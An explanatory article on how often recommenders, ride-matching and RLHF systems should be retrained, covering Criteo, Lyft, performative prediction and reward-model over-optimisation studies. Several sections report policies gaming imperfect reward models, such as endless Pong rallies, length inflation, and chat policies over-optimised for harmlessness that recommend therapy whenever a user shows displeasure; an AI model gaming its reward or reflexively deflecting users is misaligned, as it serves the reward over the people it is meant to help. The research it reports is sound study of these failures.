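To measure how much frequent updates help, the team used a public dataset of ads and clicks from the advertising company Criteo, covering seven days in chronological order. They trained a click predictor on the first five days and split the last two into 10, 50 or 100 consecutive pieces, to simulate updates roughly every five hours, every hour or every half hour. For each piece, they copied the trained parameters to the serving model and tested its predictions before training on that piece. For comparison, they tested a batch model, trained only on the first five days, on the same pieces.

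The score is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen clicked ad above a randomly chosen unclicked one. Random guessing gives 50%.

| Interval between updates | Online training, AUC (%) | Batch training, AUC (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66 | 79.42 | 0.24 |
| 1 hour | 79.78 | 79.44 | 0.34 |
| 30 minutes | 79.80 | 79.43 | 0.37 |

Even the slowest online schedule achieves most of the gain over the batch model. Some of that gain may come from having more data, because the online model also trains on the last two days, which the batch model does not. The comparison between intervals is fairer, since all three online models train on the same data in the same order.

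Shortening the interval from five hours to one adds 0.12 points, and shortening it again to half an hour adds 0.02. The second step also removes much less delay. The newest data in the serving model are on average two and a half hours old with a five-hour interval, half an hour old with hourly updates, and a quarter of an hour old with half-hourly updates. Both steps therefore gain 0.06 to 0.08 points per hour of delay removed. Liu and colleagues conclude that the interval should be as short as possible, but if that rate held below half an hour, even instant updates would add only about 0.02 points to the half-hourly score on this dataset.

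They also ran a seven-day live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models. Online training improved the AUC over batch training by 14.0% to 18.1% every day. The Criteo gain, expressed the same way, is under 0.5%. Liu and colleagues don't explain how they computed the live percentages or say how old the batch model was, so the size of the gain is hard to interpret. A 16% gain would raise an AUC of 70% to 73.2% if they measured improvement relative to random guessing, or to 81.2% if they measured it relative to the whole score.

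### How quickly other recommenders decay

Eight years earlier, Facebook had measured how much predictions worsen as a model ages. For *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014), its engineers trained click predictors on one day of data and tested them on the days that followed. The predictions got worse as the gap grew, and retraining daily instead of weekly reduced the error by about 1%. Combining decision trees with logistic regression helped more, beating either method alone by over 3%.

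The decay also occurs in much larger systems. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) used a terabyte-scale record of ByteDance traffic and found that accuracy fell quickly without updates and recovered sharply after each one.

Some developers deliberately let part of a recommender lag behind users' latest activity. *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (2026) describes an advertising system in which a large model of users' long histories runs on its own processors, separately from the part that answers each request, so its output may not reflect a user's latest clicks. In live tests, the system still raised its main measure by 2.77% on search ads and 2.10% on a wider advertising network, though the tests didn't isolate the effect of any delay.

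Developers can update a model often without training it on all the new data. *Efficient Dataset Selection for Continual Adaptation of Generative Recommenders* (2026) found that chosen subsets of the new data could improve a recommender while saving computation. The method was designed to select examples whose effects on the model matched those of the wider data.

Recent recommenders also update more of their parts on separate schedules. Gryphon-v2 updates its live model every ten minutes. Each update takes tens of minutes, so the live model has usually learned from events less than an hour old. A second model, the teacher, provides training targets but never serves recommendations, and the developers refresh it once a day. In *Sona Technical Report* (2026), the teacher is frozen while the live model keeps learning, and half of all user actions reach the live model within 45 minutes. Sona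 also trains candidate versions on the same stream of events, so its developers can evaluate a change without interrupting the version that users see.

*TAGR* (2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes a recommender for live-stream advertising that updates both its policy and its reward model from one stream of user actions. The reward model estimates how engaging and profitable each candidate recommendation would be. The system blocks training signals from reaching the reward model while it scores candidates, which keeps the scores stable. Updating both models together keeps the policy from training against an outdated reward model, but it also means that both learn from users' reactions to recommendations the policy chose.

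### Lyft's drivers and the value of a destination

Lyft, a ride-hailing company, faces a more direct version of this problem, because its matching system moves the drivers it will need later. A driver it sends from downtown to an airport will be available half an hour later at the airport, not downtown. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally et al., 2023) describes how Lyft began to take these effects into account.

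Every few seconds, Lyft gathers all waiting riders and available drivers and solves one matching problem for the whole group. Waiting to match riders as a group can reduce total driving time, because the driver nearest to one rider may be more useful to another. Suppose that driver A is three minutes from rider 1 and ten minutes from rider 2, while driver B is two minutes from rider 1 and five from rider 2. Sending rider 1 the nearest driver, B, leaves A for rider 2 and takes 12 minutes of driving in total, while swapping the drivers takes 8.

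The system assigns a weight to each possible match and picks the combination with the highest total. Lyft's new method learns these weights from driver values. A driver's value, V(s), is the amount an average driver at a given location and time, s, can expect to earn over the following hours. If two drivers start in Oakland at 7 am and earn $300 and $150 that day, the value of that starting point is their average, $225.

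The weight of a match is the fare plus the change in the driver's value. Suppose a driver is in a place worth $150. A $30 trip ends in a quiet suburb worth $120, and a $20 trip ends in a busy district worth $180. Ignoring cancellations and the discount for time, the first trip has a weight of 30 + 120 − 150 = 0 and the second has a weight of 20 + 180 − 150 = 50. The system favors the cheaper trip because it leaves the driver where more riders are waiting.

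After each match, the system updates the value of the starting point:

V(s) ← V(s) + α(r + γᵈV(s′) − V(s)),

where r is the fare, s′ is the destination, d is the length of the trip, γ is a discount for time, and α is the learning rate. If Oakland is worth $225 and a $45 trip ends in a place worth $200, the term in brackets is $20, again ignoring the discount. With α = 0.1, Oakland's value rises to $227. When a driver waits without a ride, the value of that place falls slightly every four seconds.

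Earlier ride-hailing systems learned such values from historical data and then kept them fixed for a period such as a week. Lyft updates its values in real time. In Miami, they rose above the previous week's level on New Year's Eve, when demand increased and drivers were scarce, and returned to it later in the week. The values are also always those of the current matching policy, so the data are on-policy.

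The reward in this system is the fare, so there is no reward model to go out of date. Lyft estimates the values with a simple sum of factors such as area, time of day and vehicle type. It decided against a deep neural network because it would not be transparent enough for such a critical system.

### Switching the system on and off

Lyft could not test the method with an ordinary A/B test that assigned half its riders to it, because both halves would share the same drivers. If the method put more drivers in the right places, riders in the control group would benefit too, and the test would underestimate the improvement.

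Instead, Lyft ran a switchback experiment in 2021, turning the method on and off for everyone in a region at the same time. In a simplified version with one-hour periods, a coin toss determines whether the first hour uses the new method, and the second hour gets the opposite setting. The following week reverses every assignment, so each hour of the week runs once with the method and once without it. Each region follows its own random schedule.

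Drivers take time to redistribute after each switch. Most measures took two or three hours to settle, so Lyft needed periods longer than four hours and discarded the data around each switch. The experiments took so long because a week contains only 42 four-hour periods, compared with 168 one-hour periods. The main experiment lasted a month and covered all of Lyft's regions.

During the hours with the new method, the share of requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13%. Rider cancellations fell by 3%, and the share of rides with five-star ratings rose by 1%. Using internal models, Lyft estimates that these results add over $30 million in revenue a year. The company introduced the method everywhere in 2021.

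Behdin and colleagues present Lyft as evidence for learning continuously after release. The experiment doesn't isolate that benefit, because the control hours used matching without learned driver values. The gain therefore combines the effects of considering where a trip will leave the driver and of updating that judgement in real time. A third set of hours, with the same values updated once a week, would have separated the two. The experiment could also miss slow effects. If better matching leads drivers to work longer hours over several months, they will be on the road during control hours too.

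Azagirre and colleagues say that online learning is rare in critical systems because "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult for many people". An early version of their own system left out some complexities of the marketplace and recommended poor matches in a fair number of cases. An online learner also reacts to changes other teams make, so launching it required agreement across the company.

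### When a prediction changes the outcome

Other systems besides recommenders can change what they predict. A bank that considers a borrower risky may charge a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies such cases, in which a model helps create the data it will next train on. Behdin and colleagues list four sources of change after release, and this is the only one that the system itself causes.

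D(θ) is the data that the world produces while a model with parameters θ is in use. Retraining means choosing the next parameters to minimise the average loss on D(θ). If retraining returns the same θ, the model is stable and further retraining won't change it.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining always settles at a single stable point if

ε < γ/β.

Here the sensitivity ε is the most the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit. The constant γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, or how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when either the parameters or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks whenever this ratio is below one.

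In the simplest example, the model is a single number, its prediction, and the outcome is 1 + e times the last prediction. Training minimises the squared error, for which γ and β are equal, so retraining settles if e is between 0 and 1. Each round sets the new prediction to the latest outcome. Starting from a prediction of zero gives:

| Round of retraining | Prediction, e = 0.5 | Prediction, e = 1.2 |
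|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.64 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 5.37 |
| 10 | 1.998 | 25.96 |
| 20 | 2.000 | 186.69 |

With e = 0.5, the predictions approach 2, where prediction and outcome match (1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2). With e = 1.2, any rise in the prediction raises the next outcome by 1.2 times as much, so the predictions grow without limit. A stable point exists at −5, but retraining moves the predictions away from it.

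The theory assumes that a given model produces the same data whenever it is in use, but a user who has watched cooking videos for a year may react differently from a new user. Neural networks also generally lack the curvature that the theorem requires. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), retraining isn't guaranteed to settle if any of the assumptions fails. It may still settle in a particular case, but a team can't use the theorem to predict that it will.

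### Faster retraining and the feedback loop

In the example with e = 1.2, the prediction passes 100 in the seventeenth round. If people react fully between rounds, that takes 17 weeks with weekly retraining and 17 hours with hourly retraining. If people react more slowly, the predictions still grow, but only as fast as people react. With e = 0.5, more frequent retraining brings the prediction to 2 sooner. Frequent retraining reduces the lag between the model and the world, but it doesn't remove the model's influence on the world.

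Smaller updates can help when the feedback works in the opposite direction. Suppose predicted traffic jams make drivers choose other roads, and e is −1.2. Starting from a prediction of 0, full retraining gives predictions of 1, −0.2, 1.24 and −0.49, which swing further each time. If each update moves the prediction only halfway to the latest outcome, the predictions are 0.5, 0.45 and 0.455, and they settle. Halfway steps don't stop the growth when e is 1.2, because every outcome is still above the last prediction.

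The feedback on Lyft's values is probably self-correcting. A high value attracts drivers to a district, the extra drivers make it harder for each driver to get rides there, and the value falls. Lyft's learning rate makes each update a partial step. Recommendations can instead reinforce themselves if showing more of a topic increases the interest that the model then measures. Similar feedback can arise when a chat assistant learns from user approval.

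Accuracy scores may not reveal the problem. When e = 0.5 and retraining has settled, the model predicts 2 and the outcome is 2, although the outcome would have been 1 if the model had predicted zero. The Criteo experiment could not detect such an effect because users had clicked on those ads before the test began, so it measured only how well a model kept up with changes that the model did not cause.

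Retraining can settle on a bad model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which retraining converges to the worst possible model, measured by each model's loss on the data it brings about. This happens when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, a range in which retraining is certain to settle. Perdomo and colleagues show that, under an additional condition on the loss, the stable model must be close to the best one, but the permitted distance grows with ε, so the guarantee weakens as the feedback gets stronger.

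To measure how much a recommender influences its own data, its developers need some data that it did not shape. They could show randomly chosen videos to a small share of users and compare those users' later interests with everyone else's. The random videos would get fewer clicks, and the comparison would have to last long enough for interests to change, even if the model updates every minute.

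## Anthropic's weekly retraining on human feedback

In 2022 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described collecting human comparisons of its current policy's answers in roughly weekly rounds. New comparisons like these can bring a reward model up to date. A reward model can go out of date even if people's preferences stay the same, because training changes the policy's answers, so they differ from the ones people compared.

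### Endless rallies in Pong

The problem was already visible in an early study of the method, which is now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained policies to play Atari games and control simulated robots without access to the true reward. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. The reward model gave each moment of play a score. If the scores in two clips add up to r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

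e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂).

A clip that scores one point more than another should therefore win 73% of the time.

In this continuous pipeline, the policy played, people compared clips of its play, and training updated the reward model, all at the same time. The team asked for comparisons most often at the start and halved the rate each time the number of training steps doubled. The early comparisons gave the policy a usable reward model, and later ones covered the new situations it reached.

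To test how much the later comparisons mattered, the team ran a version using only comparisons from the beginning of training, and it performed poorly. In Pong, a simple table-tennis game, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, probably because early clips contained little skilful play.

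In these tests, a program replaced the human and always chose the clip with the higher true reward, so its preferences could not have changed. The team ran each Atari game only three times, but the result is hard to explain except by the timing of the comparisons.

### Weekly rounds with crowdworkers

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic applied the same idea to a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers chatted with the assistant and chose the more helpful of two answers at each turn. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the more harmful of the two.

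The team first tested how far it could trust a reward model. It split its comparisons in half, fitted one reward model to each half, trained a policy against the first model and scored the policy's answers with both. The two models gave similar scores until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the model used in training gave higher scores than the other, a sign of over-optimisation. The test could miss errors that both models shared.

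Bai and colleagues thought that the reward model had seen too few high-scoring answers, so they set up a loop to collect more:

1. Deploy the best current policy to the crowdworkers.
2. Collect their comparisons of its answers.
3. Mix the new comparisons with the old ones and train new reward models on all of them.
4. Train new policies against the new reward models, and return to the first step.

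Anthropic retrained its models on human feedback about once a week for five weeks. It called the method "online", but each round trained new models instead of updating the existing ones, so the method was a batch pipeline with short rounds.

RLHF tends to make a policy's answers less varied, which would also make the next comparisons collected from it less varied. The team therefore deployed several checkpoints at once, from different rounds and different points in training.

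By the end, Anthropic had comparisons from three sources. The last column shows how accurately the final reward model predicted the workers' choices in data held back from training.

| Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmfulness comparisons | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| Best of several answers (usually 16), chosen by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
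| RLHF policies, updated about weekly | 22,000 | None | 67% |

Each weekly round added only about 4,400 comparisons to the 140,000 the team already had. But the new ones contained more of the high-scoring answers that the earlier data lacked. Accuracy was lower on them because good answers are harder to tell apart. The evidence that the answers improved is partly circular, since the scores came from a reward model trained on the same three sources.

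### Testing the weekly rounds

Human preferences are a more independent test. Crowdworkers compared the models in conversation, and the team converted their choices into Elo ratings. The workers clearly preferred the models from the weekly rounds to models trained only on the first two sources.

Bai and colleagues point out that this comparison was uneven because the newer models had about 20% more data and better training settings. Their reward model, for example, could process conversations twice as long. The team therefore trained two more policies with identical settings and equal amounts of data. One used 44,000 comparisons from the original assistant, and the other used about 15,000 from each of the three sources. Workers preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

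This removes both problems, but it doesn't isolate the effect of weekly updates. A third of the mixture was best-of-several answers, which needed no weekly retraining, and the team didn't test 22,000 comparisons collected from a single RLHF policy. The experiment therefore supports using comparisons of better answers, but it can't show how often the policy generating those answers needs to change. The group of crowdworkers also changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues think the group's quality probably improved, which would favour the later data.

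The final reward model still predicted much higher Elo ratings than the workers' choices produced. Much of the gap came from the prompts. During training, the policy wrote only the last answer in a conversation, and older models had written the earlier ones. In the workers' tests, the models being compared wrote all of the assistant's answers, so the conversations developed differently. New comparisons had kept the reward model closer to the policy, but the logged conversations used as prompts were still out of date.

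The weekly rounds collected no comparisons about harmful requests, although the team had seen policies over-optimise for harmlessness earlier in the project. Many had learned to recommend therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Their harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the training data, while their helpfulness could still improve. More comparisons of the same kind might not have helped, because workers picked the more harmful answer at every turn and the conversations rarely showed how to respond well to a harmful request. The team reduced the over-optimisation by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

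Meta retrained its Llama 2 chat models in similar rounds. *Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive versions, trained as new batches of human comparisons arrived. The third version was trained only on answers sampled from the second, while later versions also reused the best answers from all earlier ones.

### The over-optimisation curve

Measuring exactly when a policy starts to get worse would take many human comparisons, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a large, fixed reward model. They called it the gold model and defined its preferences as correct. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, trained policies against those smaller models, and then used the gold model to measure the policies' true quality.

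They also needed a measure of how far a policy had moved from its starting point. For each answer the trained policy gives, take the logarithm of its probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the starting policy. The average of these logarithms is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero if the policies are identical. Gao and colleagues used its square root, d, as the distance, and found that the gold score after reinforcement learning follows

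R(d) = d(a − b ln d),

where a and b are positive constants that depend on the reward model. The starting policy has a score of zero.

The slope of this curve is a − b ln d − b. It is zero at the peak, so

ln d = a/b − 1.

Substituting this into the formula gives a peak score of b × d. The score falls back to zero where ln d = a/b. This point is always about 2.7 times as far from the start as the peak.

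Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.6 and b is 0.2. The peak is then at ln d = 2, so d is about 7.4 and the KL divergence is about 55.

| Distance, d | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 25 | 1.39 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 1.48 |
| 12 | 144 | 1.24 |
| 20.1 | 403 | 0 |
| 25 | 625 | −1.09 |

Most of the policy's improvement comes early. Between distances of 5 and 12 the score changes little, so a team could easily train past the peak without noticing. Beyond a distance of 20, the policy is worse than before training, although the reward model that trained it may still give it rising scores. The formula is only an empirical fit, and Gao and colleagues say it probably fails very close to the start, where its slope would be infinite.

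They attribute most of the decline, and so most of b, to answers unlike the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers even when the extra length no longer helps. Larger reward models had a smaller b. In the example, reducing b from 0.2 to 0.15 roughly doubles the peak score.

Many developers subtract a penalty from the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty had about the same effect as stopping earlier and did not improve the gold score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

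### The predicted gain from more rounds

Gao and colleagues also used the curve to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model. Suppose a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the final score is

k × (d/k) × (a − b ln(d/k)) = d(a − b ln d + b ln k).

The extra rounds therefore add b × d × ln k. In the example, one round covering a distance of 7.4 gives a score of 1.48, while four rounds covering the same total distance give 3.53. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds about 1.02, so going from monthly to fortnightly retraining would help as much as going from fortnightly to weekly.

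Gao and colleagues expect the formula to break down when the rounds are too short, and they did not test it on repeated rounds. If people provide comparisons at a constant rate, shorter rounds each bring fewer new ones, which makes it less plausible that b stays constant. In these experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not improve it.

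More data generally reduced over-optimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the effect, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out. A team therefore can't use this curve to calculate the best interval between rounds, let alone predict the effect of updating after every batch of comparisons.

### What to keep from one round to the next

A team that retrains in rounds also has to decide what to carry over from one round to the next. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested several options, again with a fixed gold model in place of people. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 410 million, and most of the reward models had 70 million. In each of four rounds, the policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, the gold model chose the better answers, and the researchers trained a new reward model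 and then a policy. They repeated nearly every setup eight times with different random seeds.

They compared three ways of using the data:

- train the reward model only on the latest comparisons
- train it on all comparisons so far
- train it on a sample from all rounds, equal in size to one round

Training on everything gave the best gold scores, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. The other two methods also did much better than a single round. Beyond a KL divergence of about 200, the first-round policy had negative gold scores, while the fourth-round policies still had positive ones.

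By the fourth round, the reward model trained on everything had four times as much data as the others, which probably explains most of its advantage. With equal amounts of data, the reward model trained on a sample from all rounds did slightly better than the one trained only on the latest comparisons, so the old comparisons did no visible harm. Policy gradients need recent rollouts, but a comparison remains valid whichever policy wrote the answers, as long as people's preferences stay the same. That condition held in this experiment because the gold model's preferences never changed, but the preferences of a real product's users may change.

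A team can also keep old reward models and combine them with the newest one. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the models' scores, averaging their weights and using the lowest score. With the small reward models, averaging scores or weights did about as well as using the newest model alone. By the fourth round, with reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or using the lowest one came close to the results of training on all the data. Both methods require running every old reward model during training.

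The starting point of each new policy mattered most when an earlier round had gone wrong. Restarting from the original policy in every round, as Anthropic did, was the most reliable method, and continuing from the latest policy was the least reliable. Policies that continued this way over-optimised in the first two rounds, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth, even with newer reward models. OpenAI Five had also continued from its earlier weights, and it levelled off below the version that OpenAI trained from scratch.

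Wolf and colleagues also tried a compromise, starting each new policy partway between the previous round's starting and final weights. The average score improved steadily but did not catch up with that of full restarts, and the method could not recover runs that had over-optimised badly. Wolf and colleagues suggest that the compromise might catch up after more rounds. Full restarts discard what the policy has learned, which limits how far it can improve.

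These results complicate the prediction by Gao and colleagues. Their formula assumes that distances add up, as they would if each policy continued from the last one, which is the method that failed. But the formula also assumes that each round covers only a short distance, and Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps per round, long enough to pass the peak. Stopping earlier might have prevented much of the damage.

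Even with the best methods, gains became small after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. The models were tiny by current standards, so these numbers may not hold for a large assistant. Still, the best setup closely resembles Anthropic's, which kept all its comparisons and restarted the policy each round.

### A model that judges its own answers

Developers can also train a policy without a separate reward model, for example with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the better answer in each comparison relative to the worse one. This does not prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve from Gao and colleagues also fits the results of DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score.

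Another approach keeps a judge but updates it together with the policy. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used the same model as both policy and judge. They trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 model-generated examples of how to score answers, keeping only the scoring examples that agreed with human rankings. This produced the first version, M1.

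A separate, fixed model generated new prompts. M1 wrote four answers to each prompt and scored each answer from 0 to 5 three times. The team paired the answers with the highest and lowest average scores, then trained M1 on about 4,000 of these pairs with DPO to produce M2. M2 then wrote and scored its own answers in the same way, and training it on about 7,000 pairs produced M3.

| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
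|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4 | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Agreement with human rankings when judging pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length, relative to M1 | 1 | 1.42 | 2.34 |

The model improved at both jobs, even though the later rounds contained no new examples of scoring. Its answers also more than doubled in length. Yuan and colleagues note that longer answers tend to get higher ratings, so length may explain part of the rising win rate. The researchers themselves compared answers to 50 prompts in a blind test and also found that later versions had a larger advantage over a baseline model. The model made little progress in mathematics and logical reasoning. The team ran only three rounds and did not test safety.

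The improvement in judging was measured against human rankings of answers that people had written before the experiment. It doesn't show whether M3 judged its own, much longer answers correctly, and errors there would affect the next round. M3 could be up to date with the policy and still have the same weaknesses.

The judge's instructions, which belong to the strategy layer, made a much larger difference than the extra rounds. A model trained only on the human-written answers agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time with the team's scoring prompt, but only 26.6% with another. A team could therefore change the reward drastically by changing the prompt, without retraining the judge.

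Later studies found that self-rewarding soon reaches a limit. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) repeated the method with a smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The win rate rose from 26.93% after the first round to 34.87% after the third, but only to 35.49% after the fourth. When the researchers also trained the model to judge better, by having it evaluate its own judgements, the win rate reached 39.44% after four rounds. Both methods' final answers had almost the same average length, so length doesn't explain the difference.

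*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) found that performance fell in the third round, both for its own method and for one that used a prompted judge. The paper suggests that reusing the same prompts in every round may have contributed to the decline. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that existing self-rewarding methods perform poorly in mathematics, and proposes having the model judge each step of a solution separately.

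*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies a simpler case in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it. Training makes the model's most likely answers even more likely. This can help if the most likely answer is right but the model doesn't always give it, and it does harm if that answer is wrong. A prompted judge works differently, but Yuan and colleagues also concluded that their method mainly helped the model use knowledge it already had. Correcting an error that the policy and the judge share requires information from outside the model, such as the new human comparisons Anthropic collected each week.

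## DeepMind's comparison of offline, periodic and online feedback training

Anthropic's experiment did not show how often the policy that writes the answers has to change. In March 2026, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, which tested a single long round of training, about eight shorter rounds, and an update after every 64 comparisons, all on the same task. Their best method needed less than a tenth as many comparisons as the single round. That method also selected which answers to compare, so the schedule explains only part of the reduction.

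### One task, four algorithms

The policy was a nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma that had learned from examples of good answers but had not yet gone through RLHF. The team used 200,000 prompts for training, 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for the final evaluation, covering subjects such as coding, writing and science. For each training prompt, a rater chose between two answers.

The rater was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human choices. It converted the two answers' rewards into probabilities with the formula Christiano and colleagues used, then picked an answer at random according to those probabilities, so it sometimes picked the one with the lower reward. To measure progress, the team had the trained policy and the starting policy answer the same 1,000 prompts and averaged the rater's probability of picking the trained policy's answer.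 This average is the win rate, and 50% means no improvement.

With 64 comparisons in a batch, 200,000 comparisons make 3,125 batches. The four algorithms use them as follows:

1. Offline: the starting policy writes all the answers. The team fits a reward model to the comparisons and then trains the policy against it.
2. Periodic: after every 400 batches, or 25,600 comparisons, the team trains a new reward model on all the comparisons so far, and then a new policy. Both start from their original weights. The new policy writes the answers for the next period.
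3. Online: after every batch, the team updates the reward model and then the policy, and both continue from their latest weights.
4. Information-directed: the same as online, but the algorithm sends the rater the pair of answers whose outcome is most uncertain.

| | Offline | Periodic | Online | Information-directed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds of updates in 3,125 batches | 1 | About 8 | 3,125 | 3,125 |
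| Author of the answers | Starting policy | Policy from the last period | Latest policy | Latest policy |
| Pair sent to the rater | Random | Random | Random | Most uncertain |

Restarting requires more training when periods are short. The second period trains on 800 batches, the third on 1,200, and so on, for a total of about 14,300 batches of training on 3,125 batches of data. Restarting after every batch would bring the total to nearly five million. The online algorithms avoid this repeated training because they never restart.

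### How a batch changes the two models

In the online algorithm, the policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts, and the rater compares two of them, picked at random. If the rater chooses answer Y over answer Y′, the reward model's weights move in the direction

∇ log p = (1 − p)(∇r(Y) − ∇r(Y′)),

where r is the model's score for an answer and p is the probability it gave to the choice the rater made. The update raises the score of the chosen answer and lowers the other. If the model had predicted the choice with 90% confidence, the factor 1 − p is only 0.1. If it had given the choice a 10% chance, the factor is 0.9, so surprising choices change the model most.

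The updated reward model then trains the policy. For an answer Y paired with Y′, the policy's weights move in the direction

(p − ½ + ε) ∇ log π(Y) − β Σ π̄(Yₗ) ∇ log (π̄(Yₗ) / π(Yₗ)).

Here p is the reward model's estimate of the probability that Y beats Y′. The first part makes Y more probable if it is likely to win and less probable if it is likely to lose. The small positive number ε is the "affirmative nudge", which prevents a collapse described below.

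The second part is a sum over the tokens Yₗ of the answer, and β sets its strength. It pulls the policy π towards an older, smoothed version of itself, the anchor π̄. Since this step leaves the anchor unchanged, the pull amounts to raising the probability of each token in the answer in proportion to the probability that the anchor gives it. After each update, the anchor's weights θ̄ follow the policy's weights θ:

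θ̄ ← ηθ̄ + (1 − η)θ.

If η were 0.99, a version's share in the anchor would halve every 69 updates. A moving anchor limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can eventually move from where it started. The penalty Gao and colleagues studied measured the distance from a fixed starting point instead.

The algorithm updates the policy several times for each comparison. It trains on the compared pair and on the highest- and lowest-scoring pair from the 16 answers, using each pair in both orders. It then makes another policy update on 64 new prompts, choosing pairs by the reward model's scores.

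### Why online training collapsed

Earlier online methods improved for a number of batches and then got sharply worse. In DeepMind's tests, going back to a checkpoint from before the collapse and lowering the learning rate to postpone it both led to lower win rates than adding the nudge.

Asghari and colleagues show that the nudge works but don't explain the collapse. The update rule suggests a likely cause. Suppose the reward model gives one answer a 60% chance of beating another. Without the nudge, the two signals are always equal and opposite, in this case +0.1 for the better answer and −0.1 for the worse one. The answers soon differ, and after that the signals act on different text. In the worse answer, training lowers the probability of the tokens the policy wrote and spreads that probability over all other tokens.

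Some of those tokens never appear in the training data. While collecting answers, the policy draws each token from its five most probable ones, so neither the rater nor the reward model scores an answer that uses a token outside those five. Training that lowers the probability of some tokens can therefore keep moving probability to text that nobody has checked.

For example, a nudge of 0.02 changes the two signals to +0.12 and −0.08. For a closer pair, where the better answer has a 51% chance, the signals become +0.03 and +0.01, so both answers become more probable. In a standard policy gradient, adding the same constant to every signal changes nothing on average, because its effects on all possible answers cancel. They don't cancel here because the policy samples only its top five tokens, so the nudge steadily moves probability back to those tokens.

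If this explanation is right, the policy update caused the collapse, not an out-of-date reward model. The nudge was enough to prevent the collapse even though it contains no information about which answer is better.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) had noticed a related effect in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. In all their runs, training lowered the probability of the winning answers in the original dataset, even though the method was designed to favour winners over losers. This can happen because the method rewards only the difference between the two answers, which can grow even as both become less likely.

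### Choosing the most uncertain pair

The reward model learns very little from comparing two answers that mean the same thing. For a prompt about whether a comment on water-rich foods was positive or negative, the least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

An ordinary reward model can't identify such pairs reliably. It may predict 50% because the answers are equally good, or because its training data included nothing like them. To tell these cases apart, the fourth algorithm adds 100 small networks, called heads, which each score an answer using the same internal representation of it.

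Each head adds the outputs of two networks that start with different random weights, only one of which is trained. The trained network learns to compensate for the untrained one on familiar kinds of answer, so the heads come to agree on those, but their scores still differ on unfamiliar answers because their untrained networks differ. The heads increase the number of parameters by well under 5%.

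Sixteen answers make 120 pairs. For each pair, every head predicts the probability that the first answer will win, and the algorithm sends the rater the pair whose predictions have the largest variance. If all 100 heads predict 50% for a pair, the variance is zero. If half of them predict 10% and half predict 90%, the average is still 50% but the variance is 0.16. The rater's choice is worth asking for in the second case because it will contradict the predictions of half the heads.

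These heads only select the pairs. A separate head, trained the same way as the online algorithm's, provides the scores that train the policy. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) had already used this kind of uncertainty to train a reward model with fewer comparisons, but they kept their language model fixed.

### Separating the schedule from the choice of pairs

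The information-directed algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. After 20,000 comparisons, or about 312 batches, the periodic algorithm was still in its first period, so all its answers had come from the starting policy.

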